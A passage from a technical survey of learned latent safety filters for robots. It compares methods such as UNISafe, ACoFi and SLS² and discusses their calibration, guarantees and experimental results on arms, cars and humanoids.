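
All three filters prevented spills, but only LatentCBF increased the number of successful lifts. All of its stalled runs came from one starting position, where the filter sometimes moved the arm into situations that the task policy had not encountered in training. In a separate test with a fixed unsafe lift, a version whose critic had not learned from the task policy spilled candy in 20% of runs. The barrier function does not provide a formal guarantee, because the latent, the dynamics and V are all learned.

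### Showing the robot what to avoid

The original filter has one fixed failure set and must be retrained to use a different one. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a person specify the failure at run time with an image of the undesired result. For example, a person can use a photo of chocolates in one corner of a table to specify that a sweeping robot should keep them out of that corner.

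AnySafe defines the margin as the negative similarity between the current latent and the latent of this image. Similarity between the world model's raw latents worked badly, so the team trained a projector network to extract the features that matter for the failure. In a simulated car experiment, the filter classified 48% of unsafe states as safe without the projector and 8% with it. During reinforcement learning, the team treated randomly chosen recorded images as failures, so the critic learned a value for each pair of current and forbidden latents. Unlike Santos's language-based filter, AnySafe can then follow a new rule without recomputing V.

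Conformal prediction sets how similar a latent must be to count as a failure. The calibration data are pairs of images that a person judges to show the same failure, and the threshold is guaranteed to recognise a chosen share of new pairs. The guarantee does not cover the value function or the backup policy. In the car simulation, the team calibrated for 99.5% recognition, but the backup policy still entered the failure set from 7.6% of the starting states where failure was avoidable. A filter trained for one fixed obstacle did slightly worse, at 9.2%, so the flexibility did not make the car less safe.

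Agrawal and colleagues used a real arm to replay 30 sweeping movements towards forbidden regions. With AnySafe, the objects were inside the region less than 2% of the time. Three fixed filters, each trained for one region, failed to recognise a new region between two of the trained ones.

AnySafe is less simple than the original method. Its projector learned from the measured positions of objects in 300 recordings, whereas the Skittles classifier needed only one marked frame per recording. A failure that depends on something other than position would need a different measure of similarity. The forbidden image must also resemble images in the world model's training data.

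### Choosing the vision network

In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared several vision networks as encoders for latent filters. They tested each network in three simulated tasks, first unchanged and then fine-tuned (trained further together with the filter). Fine-tuning reduced the number of time steps spent in the failure set in 16 of 18 comparisons.

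The most consistent encoder was a version of DINOv2 that summarises the whole image in one short vector. In a car task, episodes averaged 8.2 steps in the failure set without a filter, 5.0 with a filter that used this encoder unchanged, and 0.6 after the encoder was fine-tuned. Using all of DINOv2's patches, about 75,000 numbers, generally worked less well, possibly because the safety-relevant information is harder to find among so many. The patches still produced one of the best failure classifiers, so an accurate classifier does not ensure a good filter.

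Reducing violations sometimes also greatly reduced task success. In a task where a car must reach a goal among hazards, the fine-tuned short-vector filter halved the time the car spent in the failure set, but the car reached its goal in 26% of episodes, compared with 100% without a filter.

Fine-tuning also changes the latent, so the transition model no longer fits it. The filter must then rely on the critic's value for the proposed action instead of predicting the next latent. Whether prediction helps depends on the encoder. When a humanoid had to put an apple in a bowl without its hand touching the bowl, prediction with DINOv2's patches reduced the number of steps with violations from 3.5 to 1.9 per episode. With R3M, a network trained on first-person videos, prediction raised the number from 1.9 to 8.1, more than the 5.0 without any filter.

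One way to avoid this conflict is to leave the world model unchanged for planning and train a separate encoder for the filter. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested this in a simulated maze. With thresholds that let through about 2% of unsafe actions, the filter with its own encoder refused 16% of safe actions, while a filter that used the world model's latent refused 30%.

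### A humanoid with a camera and a laser scanner

Li's master's thesis, *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (November 2026), tested how much a world model helps with ordinary obstacle avoidance. The filter protects a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.32 m tall, by correcting its forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, while a separate controller moves the legs. Li compared filters that used a camera, a laser scanner (LiDAR) or both, each with and without a world model. The world model only predicted the next latent.

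On the real robot, Li used ten arrangements with a bin close to the straight path to the goal. The first tests used filters trained only in simulation. Li then fine-tuned these filters on 157 recordings of the real robot and repeated the tests. The table gives the share of runs with a collision:

| Sensors | Simulation, without / with world model | Real robot before fine-tuning, without / with | Real robot after fine-tuning, without / with |
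|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 30% / 27% | 80% / 80% | 50% / 40% |
| LiDAR | 20% / 23% | 30% / 20% | 10% / 10% |
| Both | 18% / 19% | 20% / 20% | 10% / 10% |

Without a filter, the robot collided in 49% of the simulated runs and all of the real ones. Adding LiDAR to the camera helped far more than adding a world model, which changed the result by at most one collision in ten real runs. This is plausible because LiDAR measures the distance to an obstacle directly.

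One collision in a filter's ten runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 39%, at 95% confidence. The filters also failed by their own definition of safety, which counts any state less than 1 m from an obstacle as a failure. After fine-tuning, even the filter that kept the greatest distance came within 0.68 m of the bin on average. The robot therefore regularly entered the failure set that the filter was supposed to keep it out of, and the 1 m limit served as a buffer that made collisions less likely.

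## What happens when the world model predicts wrongly

A latent safety filter gets both its value function and its backup policy from a world model's predictions, so wrong predictions can make both wrong. Cao and Bansal tested this with a simulated car that steers around obstacles. They trained a world model on 1,500 recorded drives, then added a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The original latent filter from Nakamura's team and two later filters designed to cope with model errors, UNISafe and ACoFi, all let the car collide.

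A faster car needs more room to turn. Suppose a car normally drives at 1 m/s, turns at up to 1.25 rad/s, and heads straight for a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. Its turning circle has a radius of 0.8 m, so it can get past if it starts to turn at least 0.52 m before the obstacle. At 1.5 m/s, the radius of the turning circle grows to 1.2 m, and the car has to start turning at least 0.70 m before the obstacle. A value function learned at the normal speed is positive between these two distances, so the filter lets the faster car drive on when it can no longer avoid a collision.

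The original filter has no check that could reveal this. It encodes a new image at every step but never compares the encoding with the world model's prediction from the previous step.

### UNISafe treats unfamiliar predictions as failures

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) introduces UNISafe for hazards that are missing from the training data. In one example, a world model is trained without any recordings of a car entering a forbidden region. When the car drives in, the predicted images show it jumping to a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions learns that entering the region is harmless.

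Like Contreras's pedestrian planner, UNISafe detects these cases by measuring how much an ensemble of small networks disagrees. UNISafe's ensemble has five to ten networks, each of which predicts the next latent state from the current latent state and action.

Each network predicts a mean and a spread, and UNISafe computes a score u for how much the networks' predictions differ. For two networks that predict a single number with the same spread σ and with means a distance d apart, its formula reduces to

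u = −log[(1 + exp(−d²/4σ²))/2]

The score is 0 when the means coincide, 0.12 when they are one σ apart, and at most 0.69. If the outcome itself is random, both networks learn a larger σ, which does not raise the score.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold ε above which a prediction counts as unfamiliar. In the simulations, the team found the score that 95% of steps stayed below in each calibration recording, then chose a threshold at least as high as that score for 95% of the recordings. As in the pedestrian planner, this limits false alarms but not the number of unfamiliar predictions that go unflagged.

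UNISafe then adds unfamiliar predictions to the failure set by changing the margin to

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. The safety Bellman equation works as before, so the unsafe set now also contains states from which the robot cannot avoid unfamiliar situations. The backup policy learns to steer back to familiar ones. If even the backup action has a score above the threshold, the robot should stop and ask a person for help.

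The team first tested UNISafe on a simulated car, with 1,000 cautious drives and only 50 random ones as training data. The original filter classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting states, the original filter's backup policy avoided the obstacle 63% of the time, and UNISafe's did so 82% of the time. With 500 random drives in the training data, the two filters were equally accurate, so UNISafe's advantage depends on gaps in the data.

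In a second simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Over 1,000 starting positions, the task policy failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with the original filter and 20% with UNISafe. But UNISafe intervened in 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the original filter, and the arm ran out of time in 8% of runs instead of 1%. On a real arm, the team replayed 50 recorded movements that had toppled a Jenga tower. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the original filter and in 8% with UNISafe.

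### When networks agree on a wrong prediction

The score depends only on the networks' predictions, not on what actually happens. In the slippery zone, the car's positions and headings are familiar from training, so every network predicts a step at normal speed. Cao and Bansal found no noticeable difference between the scores inside and outside the zone, and the score stayed below the threshold until the collision. The slippery zone violates UNISafe's stated assumption that no unknown disturbances occur during operation. Seo and colleagues also warn that the world model can be wrong in situations that count as familiar.

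Disagreement can also fade during a long prediction. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested recurrent state-space models, the type of world model that UNISafe uses, by predicting 50 steps ahead in four simulated tasks and comparing the results with the simulator. When a prediction started from an unfamiliar state, the five networks in the ensemble disagreed at first but soon agreed as closely as they did for familiar starts, even as the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The predictions seem to drift back towards situations that are common in the training data, where the networks agree. The predicted rewards were also too high.

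A filter trained on such predictions may therefore get only a brief warning when a predicted run moves outside the situations covered by the training data. That can be enough for UNISafe, which counts a whole run as a failure if the margin is negative even once, provided the score exceeds the threshold at that moment.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, report more encouraging results. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and found three kinds of hallucination, meaning predictions that look plausible but are wrong:

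- The model reconstructs the scene wrongly, for example by showing a maze with the walls of a different maze from the training data.
- The prediction barely depends on the action. A safety filter would then have no basis for telling a dangerous action from a safe one.
- Over several steps, the prediction becomes physically impossible, as when a ball in the game Pong jumps back into play after a point.

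These errors were concentrated where there was little training data. Hansen and Wang tested three warning signals, one of which measures how much the predictions vary when the model starts from different random noise. Each signal had an absolute correlation of about 0.80 with the actual prediction error. They also used one of the signals to help choose new training data. With 50 additional recordings per task, the model's average planning score on ten unfamiliar tasks rose from 0.28 to 0.33, compared with 0.36 when an expert provided the recordings and 0.12 for random actions.

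The correlations come from new recordings of the training tasks, with unchanged physics. They show that the signals can reveal gaps in the data, but they don't show that the signals would detect a car that suddenly moves faster in a familiar place.

### ACoFi tests the value function against itself

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents ACoFi, which instead adjusts the filter's threshold while the robot moves. Before each step, the critic estimates the value Q(z, a) of the chosen action. After the step, a new image gives the next latent z′, and ACoFi computes an updated estimate R by putting V(z′) into the discounted safety Bellman equation. If Q is higher than R, the critic overestimated the action's value, and ACoFi records the difference. Otherwise, it records zero. It then uses adaptive conformal inference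 to turn past differences into an allowance q. The task policy may act only if its next action has a value above q + γε + (1 − γ)ℓ(z), where ε is the required safety value and γ is the discount factor.

Under the theorem, V(z′) in the long run stays above the bound ACoFi computed beforehand in at least a chosen share of steps (80% in the car experiment). Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It applies only to the learned value, so it does not limit how often the car collides.

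The ACoFi experiments have the same limitation, because they count a step as unsafe when the learned value is too low. In a simulation where a car drives among fixed and movable obstacles, unsafe steps fell from 140 per 1,000 with a fixed threshold to 20 with ACoFi's strictest setting. The car reached an average of 5.9 goals per run without any filter, 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with ACoFi's strictest setting.

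In Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, ACoFi's recorded difference stayed at zero for several steps. The new images showed the car's true position, but V evaluated that position as if the car could still turn within 0.8 m. Q and R both depend on this assumption, so comparing them may not reveal that it is wrong. Huriot and colleagues had also tested changes in speed, but theirs were random and averaged out to the training speed, whereas the slippery zone always makes the car faster.

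### Turning the prediction error into a safety margin

Cao and Bansal's own filter compares the world model's prediction with the next observation. At each step, it does the following:

1. The encoder computes the latent z from the new image, and the filter records its distance from the predicted latent ẑ.
2. Adaptive conformal inference turns the recorded distances into a radius around the next prediction.
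3. A gradient-based search looks for the latent within this radius that has the lowest safety value.
4. If that value is at or below the threshold, the backup policy takes over.

For example, suppose the predicted latent has a value of 0.6, which can fall by up to 0.1 per unit of distance. With a radius of 1, the worst value is 0.5, and the task policy may continue. With a radius of 4.5, the worst value is 0.15. This is below the threshold of 0.2 the team used on its real robot, so the backup policy takes over.

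A very large radius would include latents that correspond to no possible scene, so the team caps it using calibration recordings. For each recording, the team finds the distance below which a fraction 1 − α_traj of the errors fall. The cap is at least this distance for a fraction 1 − α_cal of the recordings. The filter starts each episode with the radius at the cap because it has not yet recorded any errors.

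When the car entered the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the backup policy steered the car away in time. However, the radius measures only one-step error. At 20 steps per second, a car that moves at 1.5 m/s instead of the predicted 1 m/s is 2.5 cm ahead of the prediction after one step, but 50 cm ahead after one second. The value function still assumes normal speed for everything after the next step. The filter therefore intervenes early enough only if the worst latent within the one-step radius is bad enough to make up for the later errors, which the method does not ensure. An error that does not show up in the latent cannot enlarge the radius.

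### What the theorem limits

Cao and Bansal prove that, with probability at least 1 − α_cal over episodes, the share of steps in which the prediction error exceeds the radius is at most

α + α_traj + (max{α, 1 − α} + λ)/(Tλ)

Here α is the target miss rate of adaptive conformal inference, λ is its step size, and T is the number of steps. The first and last terms come from the adaptive rule, and the middle term covers steps where the error exceeds the cap.

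The real robot acted 15 times per second, with α = 0.2, λ = 0.05 and both calibration risks at 0.25. An episode of 10 s has 150 steps, so the limit is

0.2 + 0.25 + 0.85/7.5 ≈ 0.56

With probability at least 75%, the error exceeds the radius in at most about 56% of an episode's steps. This allows 84 misses, which could occur in a row and last 5.6 s. Longer episodes lower the 56% limit only to 45%. The theorem sets no limit for the remaining episodes, which could be up to a quarter of the total.

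The theorem also requires the new episode to be exchangeable with the calibration recordings. A slippery zone absent from those recordings violates this requirement, and so can the filter's own interventions if the recordings contain no recovery movements. Even when the error stays within the radius, the robot is safe only if the learned value function is correct. Cao and Bansal state that their method reacts to errors and provides no formal safety guarantee.

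### A vase and a tomato

In a larger simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 recordings, 1,286 of which ended in failure. When the model made only its ordinary errors, Cao and Bansal's filter led to the fewest failures and succeeded about as often as the other methods.

The team then made the predictions worse by changing the time step that the world model assumed, or by delaying its images by 0.2 or 0.4 s. Under these conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the original filter and ACoFi. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate, but its ensemble disagreed so often in this more complicated task that the backup policy kept taking over, and the arm often stalled before finishing. Huriot and colleagues had similarly objected that UNISafe can keep a robot out of unfamiliar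 but harmless situations.

The arm also failed to finish the task more often with Cao and Bansal's filter after the changes. They argue that this is less serious than a safety failure, because the vase is still intact and the robot can try again. But the same argument also supports using UNISafe wherever a stalled robot does no harm.

The hardware experiment used a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. A tomato that lands elsewhere counts as a failure. The team replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings in each of three conditions, with each of four filters, which gives 480 runs:

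- **Ordinary movements:** all four filters prevented a substantial number of the failures.
- **A sudden, forceful throw:** the original filter and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many.
- **Images delayed by ten steps, or 0.67 s:** the new filter still prevented many failures. The best of the others prevented half as many.

With 20 failed recordings per condition, "half as many" is a difference of at most ten runs. The replays also could not show UNISafe's main weakness, that the arm can get stuck as it did in simulation, because the recorded movement continues whatever the filter does. Searching for the worst latent raised the computing time from about 18 to 40 ms per step, which is still within the 67 ms available.

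### Training against the worst plausible prediction

A filter can also prepare for wrong predictions during training. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, bring back the opponent from classical reachability. In their safety Bellman equation, the robot chooses the best action, and an opponent then chooses the worst prediction f from a set F:

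V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of min over f in F of E[V(z′)] }

The opponent is a network that shifts the world model's prediction within two limits. The shifted prediction must stay close to the original in Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the resulting latents must resemble those in the training data. Conformal prediction sets both limits.

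The team tested this on a simulated car whose position was randomly disturbed. The car failed in 21.8% of runs with a filter that averages over predictions and in 2.1% with the new filter. The new filter classified 2.3% of safe states as unsafe, but this rose to 76% without the requirement that latents resemble the training data.

In a harder simulation, an arm had to slide one block onto another while the sliding block's weight and friction varied. The task policy failed in 54% of runs, both without a filter and with the averaging filter. A filter that used the worst of ten sampled predictions, as Nakamura's team had suggested, reduced the failure rate only to 50%, while the new filter reduced it to 19%. On a real arm that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, the new filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

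Seo and Bajcsy also tried measuring closeness by plain distance between latents, as Cao and Bansal's radius does. On a car whose steering was randomly reversed, the resulting filter classified 79% of safe states as unsafe. With the position disturbances, it classified 25% of unsafe states as safe. Even after calibration, a filter based on latent distance can be too strict in one situation and too lenient in another.

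The opponent cannot produce outcomes that the world model never learned to represent. Recordings made at normal speed contain no examples of a car moving 1.5 times as fast, so this filter would probably not account for the slippery zone. Covering that zone would require training the model on recordings in which the car's speed varies.

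## Planning from pixels with calibrated error bounds

The latent filters described so far rely on a learned value function that has not been proven correct. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, SLS², that doesn't use a learned value function. SLS² plans a path through the latent space and computes a tube around it. At each step, the tube is a region that should contain the true latent despite the world model's errors. If the whole tube avoids forbidden latents, the true path does too, as long as the assumptions behind the tube hold.

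### A latent small enough to plan with

Tubes take a lot of computation for latents as large as the one in the Skittles experiment, which has 98,304 numbers per image. The SLS² encoder compresses each image to 5 numbers for a simulated two-joint arm and to 12 for tasks with a cube or a rope. A single image does not show motion, so the state also includes the change in these numbers since the previous image, for totals of 10 and 24 numbers.

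A small network predicts the next state from the current state and the action. During training, it predicts five steps in a row from its own outputs, and the loss includes the errors at all five. With this training, the two-joint arm reached its goal in 83.5% of runs without safety constraints. The rate was 24.5% with a predictor trained on single steps and 1% with one that received past latents instead of their changes.

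### Calibrating errors, forbidden states and familiar states

The team uses conformal prediction to bound the prediction error e. A matrix Σ describes the typical size of the errors in each direction, and each error gets the score eᵀΣ⁻¹e. Calibration sets a limit q on this score, so the allowed errors form an ellipsoid. If the prediction is a single number with a typical error of 0.04, a limit of q = 6.25 allows errors up to 0.04 × √6.25 = 0.1. To cover a plan of T steps with a total risk δ, the team uses the union bound and calibrates each step at δ/T, as Lindemann's pedestrian planner does.

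A second calibration limits how often forbidden states are classified as allowed. As in Nakamura's filter, a classifier c is meant to give allowed latents positive scores and forbidden ones negative scores. Some forbidden images still get positive scores, so the method raises the threshold from zero to η, a value that only a chosen share of forbidden calibration images exceed.

The last calibration keeps the plan close to the data by fitting an ellipsoid that contains 90% of the calibration latents and requiring the whole tube to stay inside it.

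### How feedback keeps the tube narrow

Suppose the state is a single number, the action is added to it at every step, and each prediction can be wrong by up to 0.1. If the robot carries out the planned actions unchanged, the errors add up. If a feedback controller corrects half of the current deviation at every step, the largest deviation d follows the rule d_next = 0.5d + 0.1:

| Step | Largest deviation without feedback | With feedback |
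|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.175 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.188 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.194 |

If the forbidden region starts at 1, the plan may go up to 0.5 at the fifth step without feedback and up to about 0.8 with it. Feedback requires the plan to leave some of the action range free for corrections, here up to 0.09.

System level synthesis computes the plan, the feedback and the tube together. The difficulty is that the width of the tube depends on the strength of the feedback in a complicated way. If the controller corrects a fraction K of each deviation, the width at step five is a fourth-degree polynomial in K. System level synthesis therefore optimises what remains of each error at each later step. In the example, an error of 0.1 leaves 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.025, and the width of the tube is the sum of what all earlier errors have left. For a state with many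 numbers, matrices Φ describe these remainders:

Φˢ(k+1, j) = A_k Φˢ(k, j) + B_k Φᵘ(k, j)

Φˢ(k, j) is the effect of the error made at step j on the state at step k, and Φᵘ(k, j) is its effect on the action. A_k and B_k describe how the predicted next state responds to small changes in state and action. This rule is linear in the unknown matrices, which makes the problem much easier to solve. The planner also requires c ≥ η + τ at every planned latent, where τ allows for the width of the tube.

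Classical reachability classifies every state, but this method examines only the states around one plan, so it can handle many more variables. *Safe Large-Scale Robust Nonlinear MPC in Milliseconds via Reachability-Constrained System Level Synthesis* (Fang and Chou, 2026) presents the solver, which runs on a graphics processor and computes controllers for robot models with up to 75 state variables in 20 ms on average.

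### The containment theorem

Nath and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true latent stays in the tube at every step of a plan, and the corrected actions stay within their own tube. The theorem assumes that:

- at each step, the score of the prediction error is exchangeable with the calibration scores;
- the error ellipsoid at the latent the robot really reaches fits inside the one the planner used for that step;
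- the controller keeps the robot in the tube for every allowed error, with deviations from the plan following the linearised predictor.

This bound covers every step of the plan at once, whereas the one in Cao and Bansal's filter limits the share of steps with a large error.

### Results in simulation and on a real rope

The team tested SLS² on three simulated tasks with a safety rule, using 35 runs each. In Reacher, the two-joint arm must keep its second joint out of a range of angles. In Cube, an arm moves a cube without raising its gripper above 9 cm. In Rope, two arms carry a rope over a bump 16 cm high. The table gives the share of runs without a violation, followed by the share that also reached the goal:

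| Planner | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100% / 100% | 94% / 94% | 100% / 89% |
| Same constraints, no tube | 100% / 97% | 31% / 28% | 69% / 61% |
| Latent safety filter | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 37% / 37% |
| Latent Policy Barrier | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 57% / 57% |
| No safety constraints | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 54% / 54% |

The latent safety filter is the team's own implementation of the method from Nakamura's group. Latent Policy Barrier penalises plans that move away from safe recordings. The tube made a large difference to safety in Cube and Rope but none in Reacher. With no violations in 35 runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence. For Cube, which had two violations, it could be as high as about 17%.

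There is little evidence that the region of familiar latents helps by itself. Removing it from the planner that had no tube lowered the share of safe runs from 31% to 25% in Cube but raised it from 69% to 78% in Rope.

SLS² needed 0.36 s per step for Reacher and Cube and 0.65 s for Rope, and computing the tube took little of that time. The training data was recorded at 50 steps per second for Reacher and 20 for Cube and Rope, so planning a step took 7 to 18 times as long as carrying it out. A simulation can be paused while the planner runs, but a real robot would have to stop between steps or use longer ones.

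The team also had two real KUKA arms move a rope, guided only by camera images. In the trials shown in the paper, the arms stretched the rope or moved it forward to match a goal image. These trials used only the basic planner, without tubes, safety constraints or an obstacle. They show that the world model works on a real rope but don't test the safety guarantee.

### Closed-loop errors and calibration errors

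The calibration errors are measured on recordings of expert controllers, but the bounds must hold for a planner that optimises its actions against the predictor. If the predictor wrongly shows a shortcut, the planner will tend to take it, so large errors may be more common in use than in the recordings. Safety rules can also force movements that are rare in the data. In Cube, the planner without safety constraints raised the gripper too high in every run, which Nath and colleagues attribute to the model's training, so keeping the cube low probably requires such movements.

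The team argues that the recorded transitions resemble those met during planning. It also relies on the region of familiar latents, but Cao and Bansal showed with their slippery zone that a familiar latent can still come with an unfamiliar error. The calibration recordings may also be too favourable. The paper describes the calibration set as held out, but according to its appendix, the transitions come from the same expert recordings used to train the models. If the predictor trained on those transitions, its errors on them will be unusually small.

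An earlier paper from the same group, *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026), was more explicit about this risk. Its method works with ordinary physical states and gives more weight to calibration points near the planned state. Its theorem adds one term to the risk for the difference between calibration and use, and another for the distance between the planned and real states. Both terms depend on how quickly the error distribution changes, which the engineer has to assume.

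In experiments, when a simulated car moved beyond its training data, its prediction errors at first lay outside the calibrated ellipsoid and returned inside only as the car collected new data. The method planned successfully in eight of ten quadcopter runs, compared with four for a planner without error bounds.

The theorem's second assumption holds automatically for Cube and Rope because they use the same ellipsoid for every state. For Reacher, a network computes a different ellipsoid for each state. The planner uses the ellipsoid computed for the planned state, and nothing ensures that this ellipsoid is large enough for the state the arm actually reaches.

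### The missing linearisation error

The tube treats the predictor as linear near the plan, but the predictor is a neural network, so its response to a deviation is curved. Leeman, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Nonlinear Optimal Control via System Level Synthesis*, show how to account for this. The extra error is at most

μ × (largest deviation)²

where μ bounds the curvature over the whole allowed region. Their method adds this amount to the disturbance and optimises it together with the tube.

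Setting μ = 0.5 in the one-dimensional example increases the deviation after five steps from 0.19 to 0.23 with feedback, and from 0.5 to 0.69 without it. Feedback is even more valuable here because a wider tube increases the linearisation error, which widens the tube further. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) proves for a related controller that the bound can still hold when the controller replans.

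SLS² does not include a bound on linearisation error. Fang and Chou state that their solver does not formally consider this error and that including it would make plans more conservative. Srinivasan and colleagues leave it out in practice because they found it small. The containment theorem assumes that deviations follow the linearised predictor, so it does not account for the error either. To save time, SLS² also performs only one round of optimisation per step instead of repeating until the plan converges, so the plan may not satisfy its constraints exactly.

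### Adding up the risk

The team set the risk to 10% for Reacher and Cube and 40% for Rope. If this is the risk for a whole plan, the theorem guarantees only that the latent stays in the tube in at least 60% of Rope plans, so the perfect safety record in that task is far better than the guarantee.

The robot also replans after every step, and each plan adds the risk of its first step. Srinivasan and colleagues prove a bound for repeated planning that sums these risks. For SLS², the bound rises by 2 percentage points per step for Reacher, 1 for Cube and 4 for Rope. It reaches 100% after 50, 100 and 25 steps respectively, which is between one and five seconds of movement at the recorded rates.

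None of these figures includes the classifier's errors. The theorem covers only whether the latent stays in the tube, and a forbidden state inside the tube may still have a score above η. Adding the classifier's permitted error rate to the total wouldn't fix this, because that rate applies to randomly drawn forbidden images. The planner searches for a short path to the goal, so if the classifier wrongly marks one low path over the bump as free, the planner may choose it every time.

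### From a safe latent to a safe rope

Even if the latent stays in the tube and the classifier is right about every image, the rope may still touch the bump. Training rewards predictable latents but doesn't require the 12 numbers to record the height of the rope's lowest point. The labels are also approximate. The team subtracts an estimated sag from the grippers' height, but this estimate depends only on the distance between the grippers, and a swinging rope can hang lower. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) examines when a certificate for such a latent also holds for the physical system.

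*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by calibrating in physical coordinates. It keeps a latent world model but trains a second network to turn the model's predictions into vehicle positions and headings. A third network marks the unsafe areas in the current overhead image. As in the Rahaman team's method, each of the 1,000 calibration recordings supplies only its largest scaled error, so one bound covers the whole path. The planner keeps a step only if the vehicle could still stop safely after it.

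In 288 simulated parking trials with a permitted risk of 5%, no vehicle violated a constraint. Parking succeeded in 84.4% of trials with a car, 82.3% with a tractor and trailer, and 99.0% with a car in a photorealistic scene. Without the safety check, 34.4% of the tractor-trailer trials were unsafe. Stopping was easy, however, because the simulated vehicles reach a commanded speed immediately.

Kim and colleagues point out that the error bound holds for one plan exchangeable with the recordings, not for all the candidates a planner examines. The tractor-trailer planner examines up to 3,840 candidates per planning step and is more likely to choose one whose errors make it look better than it is. The calibration also leaves out errors in the marked areas. Physical coordinates make the claim easier to check, but they require recordings with measured positions, and a short list of coordinates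 can't completely describe a rope's shape.

### Forecasting safety without changing the controller

Calibrated predictions can also simply estimate the chance that a robot will be safe a few seconds from now, without planning its actions. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) do this in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* for simulated racing cars, a simulated pole balanced on a cart, and small physical cars that steer by camera. Some of their predictors estimate safety directly from recent images. Others first use a world model to forecast what will happen and then assess whether the forecast is safe, which worked better over long horizons.

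The method sorts the estimates into groups of equal size and repeatedly draws samples from each group. For each sample, it compares the average predicted chance of safety with the share of cases that were safe. Conformal prediction turns these differences into a margin. If the average prediction in a group is 90% and the margin is 3 percentage points, the method reports a chance of 87% to 93%. This range applies to averages over samples from the fixed validation data, so it does not show which cases will fail.

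Each calibration example must come from an independent run. Forecast images are also blurrier or more distorted than real ones, which can cause errors in the network that evaluates them. Mao and colleagues therefore adjust this network during use so that it gives consistent answers for altered copies of the same image. The adjustment uses no new safety labels, so it cannot detect answers that are consistent but wrong.

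A forecast that a car has a 60% chance of staying on the track does not show whether braking would help. These forecasts assess a fixed controller, whereas SLS² chooses actions and tries to prove something about their consequences. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2024), the first version of the forecasting work, explicitly leaves handing control to a person or a fallback controller outside its scope.

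## Safety information that the learned representation drops

A robot can keep its latent state inside a calibrated tube and still fail if that state does not record what makes the situation dangerous. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy test this with an arm that holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must lift the pan before the wax gets hotter than 72 °C. An infrared camera shows the wax's temperature, but an ordinary colour camera shows only whether the wax has melted.

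The team trained one world model on colour images and another on colour and infrared images, using 180 recordings of a person lifting the pan by remote control. It then built a latent safety filter on each, following the original method from Nakamura's team. The task policy kept the pan on the hotplate, so only the filter could prevent overheating. In 20 trials, the filter with both cameras lifted the pan every time, while the colour-only filter lifted it three times.

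The colour-only filter took over from the task policy before the wax reached 72 °C on average, but its backup policy then usually left the pan in place. The world model had not learned that lifting the pan helps. In one recording the team examined, the model predicted overheating even while the arm was lifting the pan.

In a simulated version, a vehicle stands on a hot plate, and any burn becomes visible in the colour image only after it drives off. The colour-only filter learned to keep the vehicle on the plate, where the burn never becomes visible. With infrared images, the filter learned to move the vehicle off the plate before it overheated.

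### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy call the wax problem an estimation gap, because the robot cannot tell from its observations whether it is already in the failure set. The Skittles hidden inside their bag are an example of a prediction gap, in which the robot can observe a failure once it has happened but cannot tell from its observations that it is coming.

The team detects an estimation gap by measuring how much an image reduces uncertainty about whether the label is safe or unsafe. Colour images of the wax removed about 22% of that uncertainty, and infrared images removed about 80%. The difference looks much smaller when measured by accuracy, which was 87% for colour and 97% for infrared, because most images are safe and a classifier that always answers "safe" would also score well.

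The remedy for the wax was to use the infrared camera only during training. The world model received colour images but had to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared images. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials (reported 95% confidence interval of 80% to 100%). This training improved the model's prediction of what lifting does, but the colour images still contained no more information about temperature than before. The filter could therefore intervene correctly, but its timing was less precise. It took over at about 67 °C on average, with a standard deviation of about 4 °C, compared with 71 °C and 1.5 °C for the filter that had the infrared camera in use.

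In the test of the prediction gap, a robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Spilled grains can be counted in camera images, but the images don't show whether the bottle is full. In 50 pours from a full bottle, the world model that used only the camera assigned a failure probability below 20% to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A world model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

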